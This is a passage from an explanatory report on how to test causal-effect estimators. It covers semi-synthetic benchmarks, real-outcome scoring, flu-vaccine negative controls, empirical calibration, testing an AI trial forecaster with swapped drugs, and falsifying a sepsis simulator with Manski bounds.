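Flat and Reversed both get the average effect exactly right. But Flat doesn't distinguish between the children, and anyone who followed Reversed would give the places to the children who gain least. High overstates the average effect by half but has the lowest PEHE, because it is wrong by the same 2 points for every child. It also puts the children in the right order.

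PEHE² equals the squared error in the average plus the variance of the individual errors. For High that is 4 + 0, and for Reversed it is 0 + 40. So PEHE can never be smaller than the error in the average, and a method with a very low PEHE must also be good on average. But being good on average doesn't guarantee a low PEHE. The comparisons with job-training and drug trials mostly checked averages, so a method could have passed them all while being as wrong about individuals as Reversed.

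### How the formula picks the winner

*Learning Representations for Counterfactual Inference* (2016) was one of the papers that introduced Hill's dataset to machine learning. By 2021, almost every paper at the major machine-learning conferences that proposed a new method for this kind of problem used it, according to *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* by Curth, Svensson and colleagues (2021). (CATE, the conditional average treatment effect, is the average effect for people with given characteristics.) Curth and colleagues wanted to know why, in earlier tests, a neural network called TARNet had so easily beaten the causal forest, a popular method that combines many decision trees to estimate effects directly. Across 1,000 versions of the infant health data, TARNet's average PEHE was 0.88 and the causal forest's was 3.8.

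The exponential function in surface B explains much of TARNet's advantage over decision trees. If two children have exponents of 1 and 2 in the formula, their scores without the programme differ by about 4.7 points. If the exponents are 4 and 5, the difference is about 94 points. In both cases, the children's scores with the programme differ by 1 point. Decision trees predict by averaging similar cases, so they can't follow a curve that rises steeply beyond the range of their training data. TARNet can follow it better. It also learns one summary of each child and uses it to predict both potential outcomes, which suits a formula with the same weights β in both.

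The random weights determine how steep the curve gets, so the standard deviation of the true effects ranges from 0.04 to 51.5 across the 100 versions that Curth and colleagues examined. If PEHE is averaged over all versions, the few where effects vary most can determine which method scores best. Suppose one method has an error of 0.5 in 99 versions and 100 in the last, while a rival has errors of 1 and 20. The rival has the lower average error, 1.19 against 1.50, although it did worse in 99 of the 100 versions. In the real comparison, forests did better than neural networks where effects varied little. The versions where effects vary most are also the least believable, because the programme does enormous harm to some children in them, which doesn't fit what the original trial found.

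Curth and colleagues then added the untreated formula to the treated one, so that the exponential cancelled out of the effect and left a simple weighted sum. They kept the children, treatments and weights the same. The causal forest now performed best throughout, and nearly all the other conclusions about which methods were better reversed too.

This is strong evidence that the original ranking mostly reflected the formula. The dataset also discourages some useful research. Doctors want to know which characteristics predict who will benefit from a treatment, rather than who will do well anyway. In surface B, every characteristic that predicts one also predicts the other, so a method gains nothing by trying to separate them.

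An AI system with extensive knowledge of premature babies might reasonably predict that the smallest would respond differently to extra care. On this test, that knowledge would be useless or would make its predictions worse, because the simulated scores have nothing to do with infant development. Semi-synthetic data can test how well a system learns effects from a table of records, but not whether its general knowledge is accurate.

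### Competitions

A researcher who proposes a method and also writes the formulas for the simulated outcomes can easily favour the method without meaning to. A competition separates the two jobs, since the organisers simulate the outcomes and other people try to recover the effects. The Atlantic (later American) Causal Inference Conference, or ACIC, began running such contests in 2016. That year's data came from the Collaborative Perinatal Project, a study of pregnancies and births, according to *Robust Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Uncertainty Quantification* (2020). Organisers can vary how curved the formulas are, how much the effects differ between people and how well the treated and untreated groups overlap.

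Methods built on Bayesian additive regression trees, which add up many small decision trees and report how uncertain the result is, did well in these contests. *The How and Why of Bayesian Nonparametric Causal Inference* (2021) attributes much of the recent interest in this family of methods to that success. Doing well on problems set by independent organisers is better evidence than doing well on one's own, because it removes the conflict of interest. But when Curth and colleagues examined some of the 2016 simulations, they again found that features of the organisers' formulas systematically favoured certain methods.

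### Letting a model write the formulas

Learning simulated outcomes from data can make them more realistic. *RealCause* (Neal, Huang and Raghupathi, 2020) fits neural networks to real datasets. The networks learn how likely each person was to receive the treatment, and what range of outcomes to expect for treated and untreated people with the same records. To produce a new dataset, RealCause takes real people's records and simulates who gets treated and the outcome under each action. Users can adjust the size of the effects, how much they vary and how well the treated and untreated groups overlap.

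Neal and colleagues checked the realism of their simulated records by running statistical tests for differences from the originals. The tests found no clear difference for seven of eight datasets. The exception was LaLonde's job-training data with the PSID survey as the comparison group, where two of the tests found a clear difference.

The realism tests can only compare observed outcomes, so a generator could reproduce all of those and still be wrong about the missing ones. Something like this happened with the infant health data. Neal and colleagues' generator passed every realism test, as did a much cruder linear one. Hill's formulas supply the true effects, so Neal and colleagues could also check the effects their generator implied. Its average effect was 4.19, close to the true 4.02, but its PEHE, which measures error in individual effects, was 51.5. They attribute this error to a training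 sample of only 374 children.

Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption*, later found that even the good average was partly luck. They reproduced the error of 0.17 in the average effect, but when they tried 20 different random starting points, the mean error was 0.38 and the largest was 1.77. Across 100 versions of the infant health data, the mean error was 0.95 and the largest was 9.45. The rankings varied too, and a method that came first in one run could be among the worst in another.

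A larger sample would reduce that instability, but not hidden confounding. RealCause assumes that the recorded facts account for everything that affects both treatment and outcome. When it is fitted to LaLonde's trainees and survey members, it therefore treats the difference between the two groups, adjusted for those facts, as the true effect of training. If the trainees also differed in perseverance, which was not recorded, this "true" effect would contain the same error as the estimates it is used to check.

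*Validating Causal Inference Methods* (Parikh, Vajao and colleagues, 2022) introduced *Credence*, a tool that lets users set the hidden confounding themselves. Users supply one function for the treatment effect for each kind of person and another for the hidden bias, which is how much the outcomes of treated and untreated people with identical records would differ even if they all received the same treatment. A generative model then learns to produce data that resemble the real records while staying close to both functions. Two penalties control how closely the model must follow the functions.

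An analyst can use this tool to test how a method would perform on data like theirs if the true effect were zero and the hidden bias had a certain size. When Parikh and colleagues combined a zero effect with a large hidden bias, almost every method they tried gave a biased estimate. They suggest choosing a plausible size for the bias by leaving out each recorded fact in turn and measuring how much the estimate changes. This is a sensible starting point, but the unrecorded facts may matter more than the recorded ones.

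Parikh and colleagues also tested Credence on LaLonde's data and on Project STAR, a Tennessee trial of small school classes that had a separate group of ordinary schools for comparison. They set the treatment effect and hidden confounding to zero in the generated data, then checked whether the methods that did well on it also came closest to the trial results on the real data. They report good agreement, but the evidence is weak. The methods all had similar errors on the real data, so there was little ranking to reproduce. For Project STAR, most methods showed negligible bias on the generated data, but their estimates from the real data were far from the trial's. Parikh and colleagues suspect that the trial's result didn't apply to other schools. Hidden confounding, which they had set to zero in the generated data, would also produce such a gap.

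### Accuracy on real outcomes

Yu and Sun (2024), in *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?*, scored predicted effects without simulating any outcomes. They repeatedly drew two separate samples from each of 12 large randomized trials. They biased one so that the treated and untreated groups differed, and used the other, which was randomized, to score the predictions. They varied the size of the biased sample, the share of people treated and how complicated the selection was, which gave 36 settings. They made 100 draws for each setting and trial, and ran 16 methods on all 43,200 resulting datasets.

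Their scoring works by splitting up the squared error. If τ is the true effect for a kind of person and p is the predicted effect, then

average of (τ − p)² = average of τ² + [ average of p² − 2 × average of (τ × p) ].

Nobody knows the average of τ², but it is the same for every method, so it doesn't affect their ranking. We can rank them using only the part in square brackets, which Yu and Sun call Q. The average of p² comes straight from the predictions. The last term contains the unknown τ, but if a fair coin decides who gets treated, we can estimate each person's τ as twice their outcome if they were treated and minus twice their outcome if they weren't. For child 1 in the table above, that gives 196 or −180, depending on the coin. Both are far from the true effect of 8, but their average is exactly 8. Over a large sample the errors cancel, so Q can be estimated from real outcomes alone.

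For the four children, Q is −22 for High, −16 for Flat and +14 for Reversed, the same order as PEHE gives. Predicting no effect for anyone always gives a Q of zero, so a method with a positive Q, like Reversed here, is worse than predicting no effect.

Yu and Sun found that 62% of their estimates were worse than predicting zero for everyone. In the 25,440 datasets where predicting a single constant effect for everyone beat predicting zero, only 20% of the estimates beat that constant. Theory favours methods designed so that small errors in their models of treatment and outcome largely cancel, such as double machine learning and the causal forest. Nine of the 16 methods were of this kind, but they came first only about 30% of the time. The table gives results for some of the 16 methods, excluding the 4% of datasets where nothing beat zero.

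| Method | Came first | Worse than predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, one model for everyone | 25.5% | 6.3% |
| Ridge regression, one model for everyone | 12.9% | 31.2% |
| DragonNet, a neural network similar to TARNet | 12.1% | 43.8% |
| Causal forest | 0.5% | 76.0% |
| Boosted trees, separate models for treated and untreated | 0.5% | 76.7% |

Boosted trees, which build many small decision trees in sequence, did much better with one model than with two. A plausible reason is that two separate models make different mistakes, and subtracting one prediction from the other makes those mistakes look like effects of the action. A single model that uses the action as one input among many tends to predict small effects unless the data clearly show otherwise.

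The share of useless estimates could differ from 62% in other settings. Predicting zero is hard to beat when the true effects are small compared with the noise. Yu and Sun also used fairly standard versions of the methods, and they say that tuning for each problem might help. On the other hand, they chose how the biased samples differed from the randomized ones, so their test was probably easier than one using ordinary records, where the selection can depend on anything.

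Panagopoulos (2026), in *Real vs. Semi-Simulated*, tested whether real and semi-simulated data favour the same methods. He ran 19 methods on 112 semi-simulated datasets and five real ones. He could not compute PEHE on the real data, so he used measures that require only observed outcomes. One of these compares the outcomes of treated and untreated people among the 20% with the highest predicted effects.

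None of the three best methods on the semi-simulated data, judged by the simulated truth, was among the three best on the real data. Boosted trees with separate models for the treated and untreated groups came second on the semi-simulated data. Boosted trees with a single model came first on the real data, which agrees with Yu and Sun's results. But the methods with cancelling errors did well on Panagopoulos's real datasets and badly on Yu and Sun's.

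Part of the gap comes from the measures rather than the data. DragonNet had the best PEHE on the semi-simulated data but ranked only 13th out of 19 on average at identifying the people who gained most. This can happen even without noise. Suppose a method predicts effects of 6.5, 7.5, 2 and 0 for the four children. Its PEHE is about 1.1, better than High's, but a programme with one place left would use these predictions to choose child 2 over child 1, which it would not do with High's. Both measures are valid, so an evaluator has to know what decision the predictions will be used for before choosing one.

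A closer comparison used nearly 14 million records from the advertising company Criteo, once with the real outcomes and once with simulated ones, keeping the people and treatments the same. Separate-model boosted trees ranked first with the simulated outcomes and tied for second with the real ones, so the ranking partly carried over. The comparison included only six methods and no repeated runs.

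Panagopoulos's evidence is enough to show that doing best on semi-synthetic data is a poor reason to expect a method to do best elsewhere. It is weaker evidence for which ranking to believe, because 100 of his 112 semi-synthetic datasets are built from the records of the same 747 children, and his measures for real data agree only moderately with each other. Their average rank correlation is 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

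Neal and colleagues tested whether methods that better predict the outcomes that did occur also better estimate effects, using over 1,500 variants of common methods on their generated data. When two settings of the same kind of model were compared, the one that predicted outcomes better was at least as good on effects, typically in 80–95% of comparisons. Between different kinds of model the link was much weaker, and on LaLonde's data it almost disappeared. An AI's record of predicting what happened is therefore a reasonable guide for tuning that AI, but a poor guide for choosing between it and a different kind of system.

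### The case for simulation

Poinsot and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but argue that synthetic experiments are still indispensable, because no real dataset contains the answers needed to check counterfactual claims. Simulation also lets researchers change one condition while holding the rest fixed. They recommend starting with a simple simulated world where all the method's assumptions hold, then adding one complication at a time, such as a hidden confounder or a small sample, and measuring how much it worsens the method's results before adding the next. Researchers should also state exactly which worlds they generated and how often each kind appeared, because a method's average result depends on the mix.

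They demonstrate this on *causal normalizing flows*, a method for predicting counterfactuals that assumes outcomes depend on causes and chance in a smooth, reversible way. When they broke this assumption in one invented world by distorting the noise, the method's errors did not grow significantly. They then trained it on two worlds that produce identical observations but different counterfactuals, like the columns of the drug table at the start of this report. The method settled on the same world every time and made large errors whenever the other was true. Theory already implied that no method could tell the two worlds apart, but no real dataset could have revealed that this one fails in a consistent direction.

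In the most informative experiment on the infant health dataset, Curth and colleagues changed one feature of the formula that simulates outcomes, which showed why forests had been losing to other methods. Yu and Sun's much larger study shows that many methods do badly on real outcomes, but not why. They also used simulated outcomes, to check that Q ranks methods correctly. The mistake was to rank a whole field's methods by their results on one arbitrary formula.

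But varying assumptions one at a time can only explore problems that somebody has thought of, and Poinsot and colleagues concede that simulations leave out "unknown unknowns". It can also miss combinations of problems. A method might cope with poor overlap and with slight hidden confounding but fail when both occur, and researchers who add complications in a different order may never simulate the two together. Above all, the decision-maker needs to know whether an assumption has failed, and a simulation only shows what would happen if it did.

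A developer could test an AI adviser by using Credence to raise the hidden bias gradually from zero until the adviser starts recommending the worse action. If a tiny bias is enough, nobody should act on the advice without a trial. If it takes a bias larger than any recorded fact could produce, the advice is more robust, provided the adviser's real cases resemble the simulated ones. Simulation cannot show how much hidden bias the real records contain.

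## Flu vaccine studies: testing for effects that cannot exist

Researchers can sometimes roughly measure the hidden bias in real records by using those records to estimate an effect they already know is zero, because any effect they find must be error.

The best-known example comes from studies that compared older people who had received the flu vaccine with those who had not. For years, these studies appeared to show that the vaccine prevented a large share of winter deaths, about half in one 2007 study. But flu typically accounts for only about 5% of winter deaths, so even a perfect vaccine could not have prevented nearly that many.

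### Protection before the flu arrives

Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, studied 72,527 people aged 65 and over across eight years. They compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people during each flu season, as earlier studies had done, and also before and after it. Before the season there is little or no flu for the vaccine to prevent, so the two groups should die at about the same rate if they are otherwise alike. The table gives relative risks (the risk among vaccinated people divided by the risk among unvaccinated people) with 95% confidence intervals.

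| Period | Death from any cause | Hospital admission for pneumonia or flu |
|---|---|---|
| Before flu season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During flu season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After flu season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

The vaccine appeared to cut deaths by 44% during the flu season, but by 61% before the season began. Jackson and colleagues concluded that relatively healthy people were more likely to get vaccinated, and that this bias was large enough to explain all of the apparent benefit during the season. People who are dying or too frail to leave home may well skip a flu shot. The gap in death rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated people probably narrowed over the winter because the frailest unvaccinated people died and some of the vaccinated fell ill, which made the groups more alike.

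Adjusting for the illnesses in people's medical records made the apparent protection even larger in all three periods. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases*, a study of about 140,000 older people in Manitoba, found the same thing. This is plausibly because people with chronic illnesses see doctors often and get offered the vaccine, so vaccinated people look sicker in their records. Those records may list a diagnosis of heart disease, but the diagnosis doesn't show whether the patient can still walk to the clinic. In Manitoba the vaccine also seemed to protect better against death from any cause than against hospital admission for acute respiratory illness, though a flu vaccine should do the opposite.

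Some researchers defended the original estimates. The review *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* reports that one group suggested flu might circulate in the months around the official season, so the off-season effect could be partly real. But that would explain a weaker effect before the season than during it, and the studies found a stronger one. The review also describes a reanalysis in which the off-season effect disappeared. It used an instrumental variable, which influences who gets vaccinated but has no other connection with their health.

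Using the pre-season figure to correct the in-season one gives different answers depending on how the bias changed over the winter. If the bias had stayed at 0.39, the in-season figure of 0.56 would mean that the vaccine raised deaths by more than 40%, which is absurd. If the bias instead faded steadily from 0.39 to 0.74, it would have been about 0.54 in mid-season, and the vaccine would have had almost no effect. These data don't show how the bias changed, so the 44% estimate is unreliable and the vaccine's true effect can't be calculated from them.

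A later study of 1.4 million people in Ontario, *Effectiveness of Inactivated Influenza Vaccines in Preventing Influenza-Associated Deaths and Hospitalizations*, compared weeks of high and low flu activity within the vaccinated group and within the unvaccinated group. Any steady difference in health between the groups cancels out of that comparison. The vaccine prevented an estimated 22% of flu-associated deaths (interval −6% to 42%). If flu causes 5% of winter deaths, the vaccine prevented about 1% of all winter deaths, which is a worthwhile benefit but far less than half.

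### What makes a good control

Deaths before the flu season are a negative control, an outcome or action for which the true effect is zero. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), Marc Lipsitch and his colleagues popularised the term in epidemiology in 2010. They took the idea from laboratory scientists, who repeat an experiment without its key ingredient to check whether something else is producing the result.

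A negative control outcome is one that the action being studied is believed not to affect. The placebo test used 1975 earnings this way, and a flu vaccine study can do the same with injuries by checking whether vaccination appears to prevent them. Researchers can also keep the original outcome and test a negative control action, which is one they believe does not affect that outcome. *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies* (Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of whether childhood diseases lead to multiple sclerosis. The researchers in that study also tested broken arms, concussion and tonsil removal, none of which they believed could cause multiple sclerosis. Two of the three showed a statistically significant association with it.

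A control is useful only if it shares the sources of bias of the real question. Off-season deaths work well because frail people are less likely to get vaccinated and more likely to die, in both October and January. *Interpreting observational studies* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2014) points out that the last digit of a person's zip code would make a poor control for a study of diet. The digit has no effect on health, but it is also unrelated to wealth, habits or anything else that distorts such studies, so any method would pass. Other foods would be much better controls.

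Nobody can fully test whether a negative control has the same biases as the main question, so researchers have to argue that it does. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why the biases should be the same.

Even a sensible control can mislead. In *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats*, Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) note that a control can fail because of a bias that doesn't affect the main estimate, or pass because two biases happen to cancel. Bots and colleagues add that negative controls are sometimes poor at finding errors that pull estimates towards zero. For example, if a database randomly mixes up who took a drug, a real effect will look smaller than it is, but a true effect of zero will still look like zero.

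### Turning failures into a margin of error

Two failures out of three in the multiple sclerosis study suggest that something is wrong, but they don't show how far to distrust the main result. Schuemie and colleagues addressed this problem in 2014 with a procedure called empirical calibration. Researchers run the same method on dozens of questions whose true answer is zero, fit a bell curve to the errors, and judge the new estimate against that curve instead of against zero.

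Researchers tested three study designs copied from published research on drug side effects. As controls, they used drugs that no product label, reference book or published study linked to the side effect. About 5% of these drugs should produce a statistically significant result by chance, but 50% did in one design and 72% did in each of the other two.

One of the designs compared people who had bled in the stomach or upper gut with similar people who had not, and checked which of them had been taking the antidepressant sertraline. The odds ratio was 2.2, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 2.5, so sertraline seemed to more than double the odds of bleeding. On the logarithmic scale, where 0 means no effect, the estimate is 0.79 and its standard error s is about 0.07, which puts the estimate 11 standard errors from zero.

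But the same design gave the harmless drugs an average of μ = 0.90, an odds ratio of about 2.5, with a standard deviation of σ = 0.35. The calibrated comparison is

z = (estimate − μ) / √(σ² + s²) = (0.79 − 0.90) / √(0.35² + 0.07²) ≈ −0.3.

Sertraline's result is slightly below the average for a drug that does nothing. The p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.71. If the design makes the same errors on real effects, we can also correct the interval by subtracting 0.90 and widening it to match the spread. The corrected interval runs from about 0.44 to 1.8, which is compatible with sertraline halving the odds of bleeding or nearly doubling them.

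A bigger database would hardly change this, because more patients would shrink s but not σ, which reflects bias. A finding can still remain significant after calibration. An analysis with a different design had linked the tuberculosis drug isoniazid to liver injury with an odds ratio of 4.0, and its calibrated p-value was 0.01.

In *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) found that the procedure can substantially increase the number of real effects that researchers miss, and they called its routine use premature. A safety regulator might reasonably prefer some false alarms to overlooking a dangerous drug.

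Calibration also depends heavily on the choice of controls. Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, simulated studies with a hidden confounder. Without calibration, only 31% of the 95% intervals contained the true effect. Calibrating with controls that shared the confounder raised this to between 79% and 91%. Controls that did not share it raised the figure only to 36%, because they showed little bias and so the intervals barely widened.

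### Are errors the same when the effect is real?

Every control question has a true answer of zero, but the questions of interest often don't, so a method might do well on the controls and still underestimate large effects. *Empirical calibration of confidence intervals*, the guide to OHDSI's software, acknowledges that anyone who calibrates an interval therefore has to specify how the error changes with the size of the effect.

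The natural remedy is to add questions whose known answer is not zero. These are hard to find in medicine because researchers rarely know the exact size of a real effect, and once doctors know that a drug causes some harm, they watch for it and act to prevent it. So Schuemie and colleagues created their own in 2018. One of their studies compared two blood thinners, dabigatran and warfarin, neither of which causes ingrowing nails. They added one simulated case for every real case of an ingrowing nail among the patients on dabigatran, which doubled the risk in that group. To keep the simulated cases realistic, they assigned them mostly to patients whose records suggested that an ingrowing nail was likely.

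They did this for true ratios of 1.5, 2 and 4. A design with no adjustment for confounding gave estimates of 1.33, 1.75 and 3.30. For the original question, where the true ratio was 1, it gave 0.89. The estimate was therefore 11% too low when there was no effect and about 18% too low for the largest effect, so the objection has some merit. The next table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true ratio across all the controls, before and after calibration.

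| Design | No effect: before | No effect: after | Fourfold risk: before | Fourfold risk: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood thinners, no adjustment | 47% | 98% | 22% | 98% |
| Blood thinners, matched patients | 88% | 94% | 84% | 96% |
| Antidepressants, bleeding patients compared with others | 30% | 96% | 6% | 91% |
| Antidepressants, each patient compared with themselves over time | 60% | 92% | 38% | 94% |

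This reply is good but incomplete. The simulated cases depend only on facts in the records, so they lack the hidden confounding that affects real cases. Schuemie and colleagues concede that calibration may therefore understate the error for real effects. The high figures in the last column come from the same simulated cases, so they can't show whether it does.

### Asking an AI about actions that cannot matter

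An evaluator could test an AI forecaster in much the same way. She would mix some useless actions in with ordinary proposals, ask the AI to predict the effect of each, and count how often it predicts that a useless action will have an effect.

The useless actions in the test must seem likely to work. Any competent AI will predict that changing a hospital's logo won't cure pneumonia, so a correct answer there reveals little. A treatment that sounded promising but failed in a large trial is a better test, provided the trial's results came out after the AI's training ended. Otherwise the AI may remember the result.

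Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, ran a test of this kind on Claude Sonnet 5, a language model made by Anthropic. The model read descriptions of clinical trials and predicted the difference in outcomes between the treated group and the comparison group. Koyun then replaced the trial's drug with an unrelated one and asked again. In trials on the heart and metabolism the substitute was loratadine, an allergy drug, and elsewhere it was ezetimibe, which lowers cholesterol. (A study set in a strategy game, described later, uses a placebo change of wording for a similar purpose.)

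The predicted effects shrank by 3.5 percentage points on average, and by 7.3 points in trials with a placebo or untreated comparison group. But the slope linking the new predictions to the old ones was 0.59, above the limit of 0.5 that Koyun had registered in advance. This means, roughly, that if the model had predicted an effect 10 points larger in one trial than in another, it still predicted one about 6 points larger after the swap. Much of each forecast evidently came from the rest of the description.

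Some of this is excusable, though the excuses don't help a user who wants to know what the drug does. Companies seldom pay for a large drug trial without a reason, so the trial's existence is weak evidence that the drug works. The prompts in this test also included descriptions of the patient groups from the posted results, which may have contained clues to the outcome.

In a second test, Koyun measured how much the drug's name contributed by hiding the drug and leaving everything else in place. The model used only what researchers had registered about each trial. Across 878 comparisons from 655 trials, revealing the drug reduced the model's squared error by 20%. Even with the drug hidden, its squared error was 46% lower than that of a forecast that always gave the average effect from earlier trials. The 46% figure overstates how well a forecaster can do without knowing the drug, because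 the other details often reveal it. A smaller model that saw only the censored descriptions named the right class of drug 45% of the time, against 2% by chance.

An AI that always predicted no effect would get a perfect score on actions that have no effect, so the evaluator also needs actions that work. Koyun's real trials served this purpose, and they also revealed another weakness in the model, whose 90% intervals contained the actual result only 70% of the time.

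The evaluator can use the errors on useless actions to calibrate the AI's other forecasts. Suppose an AI predicts an average benefit of 3 points for useless actions, with a standard deviation of 4, and then forecasts a benefit of 8 points for an action it proposes. If its errors follow a bell curve, about one useless action in ten would get a forecast that high. But if the AI picked its proposal as the best of 50 options, the fair comparison is with the highest forecast among 50 useless actions, which would typically be about 12. The evaluator should therefore have the AI pick the best action from each of several batches of 50 useless ones, and check whether its real proposals get higher forecasts than those picks.

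## A computer model of sepsis patients: finding errors without the true answer

An evaluator can check a forecast of an action's effect if she knows the true effect is zero. For most actions, nobody knows the true effect, but ordinary records can still show that some forecasts must be wrong. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, used this idea to test a computer model of the human body against the records of hospital patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

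The model was the Pulse Physiology Engine, a free program that simulates the heart, lungs, blood chemistry and response to drugs. A user describes a patient, gives treatments and watches the simulated patient change. Engineers call such a model a digital twin when they use it to predict how a real system will respond to their actions. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (Nanini, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have used Pulse to train medical staff, to study whether two patients can safely share a ventilator, and to generate data for training computers to control ventilators.

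### What a correct model would get right

Comparing a simulated treatment with the results of patients who actually got it can mislead, and Cornish and colleagues use an example about cars to explain why. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but makes a car with old pads skid. Drivers with old pads know this and brake gently, so hard braking always works in the records, which don't list the age of the pads. A model that treats every car as if it had new pads will match the records perfectly, while a model that is right about both kinds of car will appear to be wrong because it predicts skids that the records don't show.

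So they define correctness by what would happen if everyone got the treatment. A model is *interventionally correct* if, for almost every starting condition and every sequence of actions, its simulated outcomes have the same distribution as the real outcomes would have if everyone in that condition were treated that way. If 30% of patients in some starting condition would have low blood pressure after two hours of fluids, about 30% of the simulated patients should too, but the model doesn't have to predict which patients they are.

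This standard for interventional predictions is enough for choosing treatments that work well on average, but it doesn't cover counterfactual predictions about one patient.

### Why records can refute a model but not certify it

Suppose 100 patients arrive in similar condition. Doctors give 40 of them a treatment, and 32 of the 40 survive. A model predicts that 60% would survive if all 100 got the treatment.

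To check the 60% forecast, we would need to know how many of the other 60 patients would have survived on the treatment. The true figure is 32% if none of them would have and 92% if all of them would have. The forecast is right only if exactly 28 would have survived, and the records would look the same whatever the number was.

Records alone therefore cannot show that a model's forecast is right. Any test that uses only the records must give the same result in all these cases, although the forecast is right in just one of them. Having records for a million patients would not help, because 600,000 of the outcomes would be missing. Cornish and colleagues prove that the same is true for sequences of treatments. If some patients did not get a given sequence, the records do not determine what that sequence would do for everyone.

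A forecast of 95%, however, must be wrong. Eight of the treated patients died, so survival cannot be higher than 92%, whatever would have happened to the rest. The records are enough to rule out this forecast, even though we can't determine the true figure from them.

Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, introduced bounds of this kind to the study of treatments. Let p be the share of patients who got the treatment, m their survival rate, and q the unknown survival rate that the others would have had with it. Then

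survival if everyone is treated = p × m + (1 − p) × q.

Since q must be between 0 and 1, the answer must be between p × m and p × m + (1 − p). In the example, the lower bound is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the upper bound is 0.32 + 0.6 = 0.92. The distance between the bounds is 1 − p, the share of patients who did not get the treatment. For an outcome on another scale, such as blood pressure, the distance is 1 − p times the range of possible values.

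The bounds require no assumption about how doctors chose whom to treat, so hidden confounding cannot make them wrong. Researchers working from a sample of patients still have to allow for chance. Certifying a model is possible only under stronger conditions. Either treatments were assigned at random, or the recorded facts and the action fully determine what happens next, as they might in some engineering problems. Even then, the records must contain enough examples of each action.

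Bounds on the difference in outcomes between two actions are much less useful. Suppose half of the 60 untreated patients survived. Survival if nobody were treated would then be between 30% and 70%, so the treatment's average effect would be between −38 and +62 percentage points. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that the bounds on an effect are always as far apart as the best and worst possible outcomes, here 100 points. For survival, they always include zero. The bounds can therefore show that an AI overstated a treatment's benefit, but they can never show by themselves that it recommended the worse of two treatments.

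Statisticians have long complained about how wide these bounds are. In 1954 William Cochran and two colleagues suggested a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in which some people don't answer, but Cochran later dismissed the results as too wide to be useful. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, replies that a wide range accurately reflects what the data show, and that researchers who insist on a single number often get it from assumptions they can't defend. Cochran's complaint holds for a doctor, who can do little with "between 32% and 92%", but an evaluator can use the same range to reject a forecast that falls outside it.

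### Treatments that change from hour to hour

Doctors adjust sepsis treatment as the patient responds. We could apply Manski's bounds unchanged by counting a whole sequence of doses as a single action, but the bounds would usually be very wide because few patients get any particular sequence.

It would help to look only at patients whose response to the first dose made the second dose likely. But some patients never got the first dose, so nobody knows how they would have responded or whether they belong in the group. Cornish and colleagues solve this by keeping every patient the records don't rule out, and assuming the worst or the best about those who left the planned sequence.

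Suppose the plan is two hours of fluids. We want to know how many patients would survive under this plan among those whose blood pressure would be low after the first hour of it. Out of 1,000 patients:

- 200 get no fluids in the first hour. Any of them might have had low pressure after fluids, so all 200 stay in the group.
- 800 get fluids. Of these, 500 then have normal pressure and drop out of the group, while 300 have low pressure and stay in.
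- Of those 300, doctors give 270 a second hour of fluids, and 216 of the 270 survive.

Of the group's 500 patients, 270 followed the whole plan, and 216 of those survived. If the other 230 would all have died under the plan, survival would be 216 out of 500, or 43%. If they would all have lived, it would be 446 out of 500, or 89%. The bounds are 46 points apart, which is again the percentage of the group that did not follow the plan.

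Suppose that 50 of the 500 patients with normal pressure also got fluids in the second hour. An analyst who ignored blood pressure would find that 320 of the 1,000 patients followed the plan, and the bounds would be 68 points apart. Testing only a well-chosen group makes the test stricter, but it also changes the question.

Cornish and colleagues prove that nobody can narrow these bounds without further assumptions. They also prove that the method needs groups of patients, such as those with blood pressure below the median, and in general gives no information about patients with one exact reading on a continuous scale. A failed test therefore shows that the model is wrong on average for a group of patients, though it may be right for some of them.

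### Testing Pulse on 11,677 patients

The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The researchers used the first four hours of records from 11,677 patients with sepsis. For each hour, they extracted the patient's dose of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They divided each dose into five levels, so each hour's treatment was one of 25 possible combinations.

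The researchers used 583 patients to choose which hypotheses to test and the other 11,094 to test them, so that they did not test a hypothesis on the same data that had led them to choose it. They grouped patients by sex, age and whether the measurement of interest was above or below its median each hour. They then kept all 721 combinations of group and treatment sequence that occurred among the 583 patients. For each combination, they tested whether the simulated average was below the lower bound and whether it was above the upper bound, for a total of 1,442 hypotheses. They ran Pulse 26,115 times, starting each run from a real patient's details.

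The bounds need a lowest and a highest possible value, but a measurement such as blood glucose has no natural maximum. The researchers therefore replaced very low and very high values with cut-offs, usually the 20th and 80th percentiles among similar patients in the set-aside data. This narrows the bounds, but the tests can then miss errors in extreme values, which may matter most for very sick patients.

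If each of the 1,442 tests had a 5% chance of rejecting a correct model, they would produce about 72 false alarms. The researchers therefore used the Holm–Bonferroni method. To count as a rejection, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 1,442, or about 0.00003. The next smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ 1,441, and so on until one misses its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across the whole study to at most 5%.

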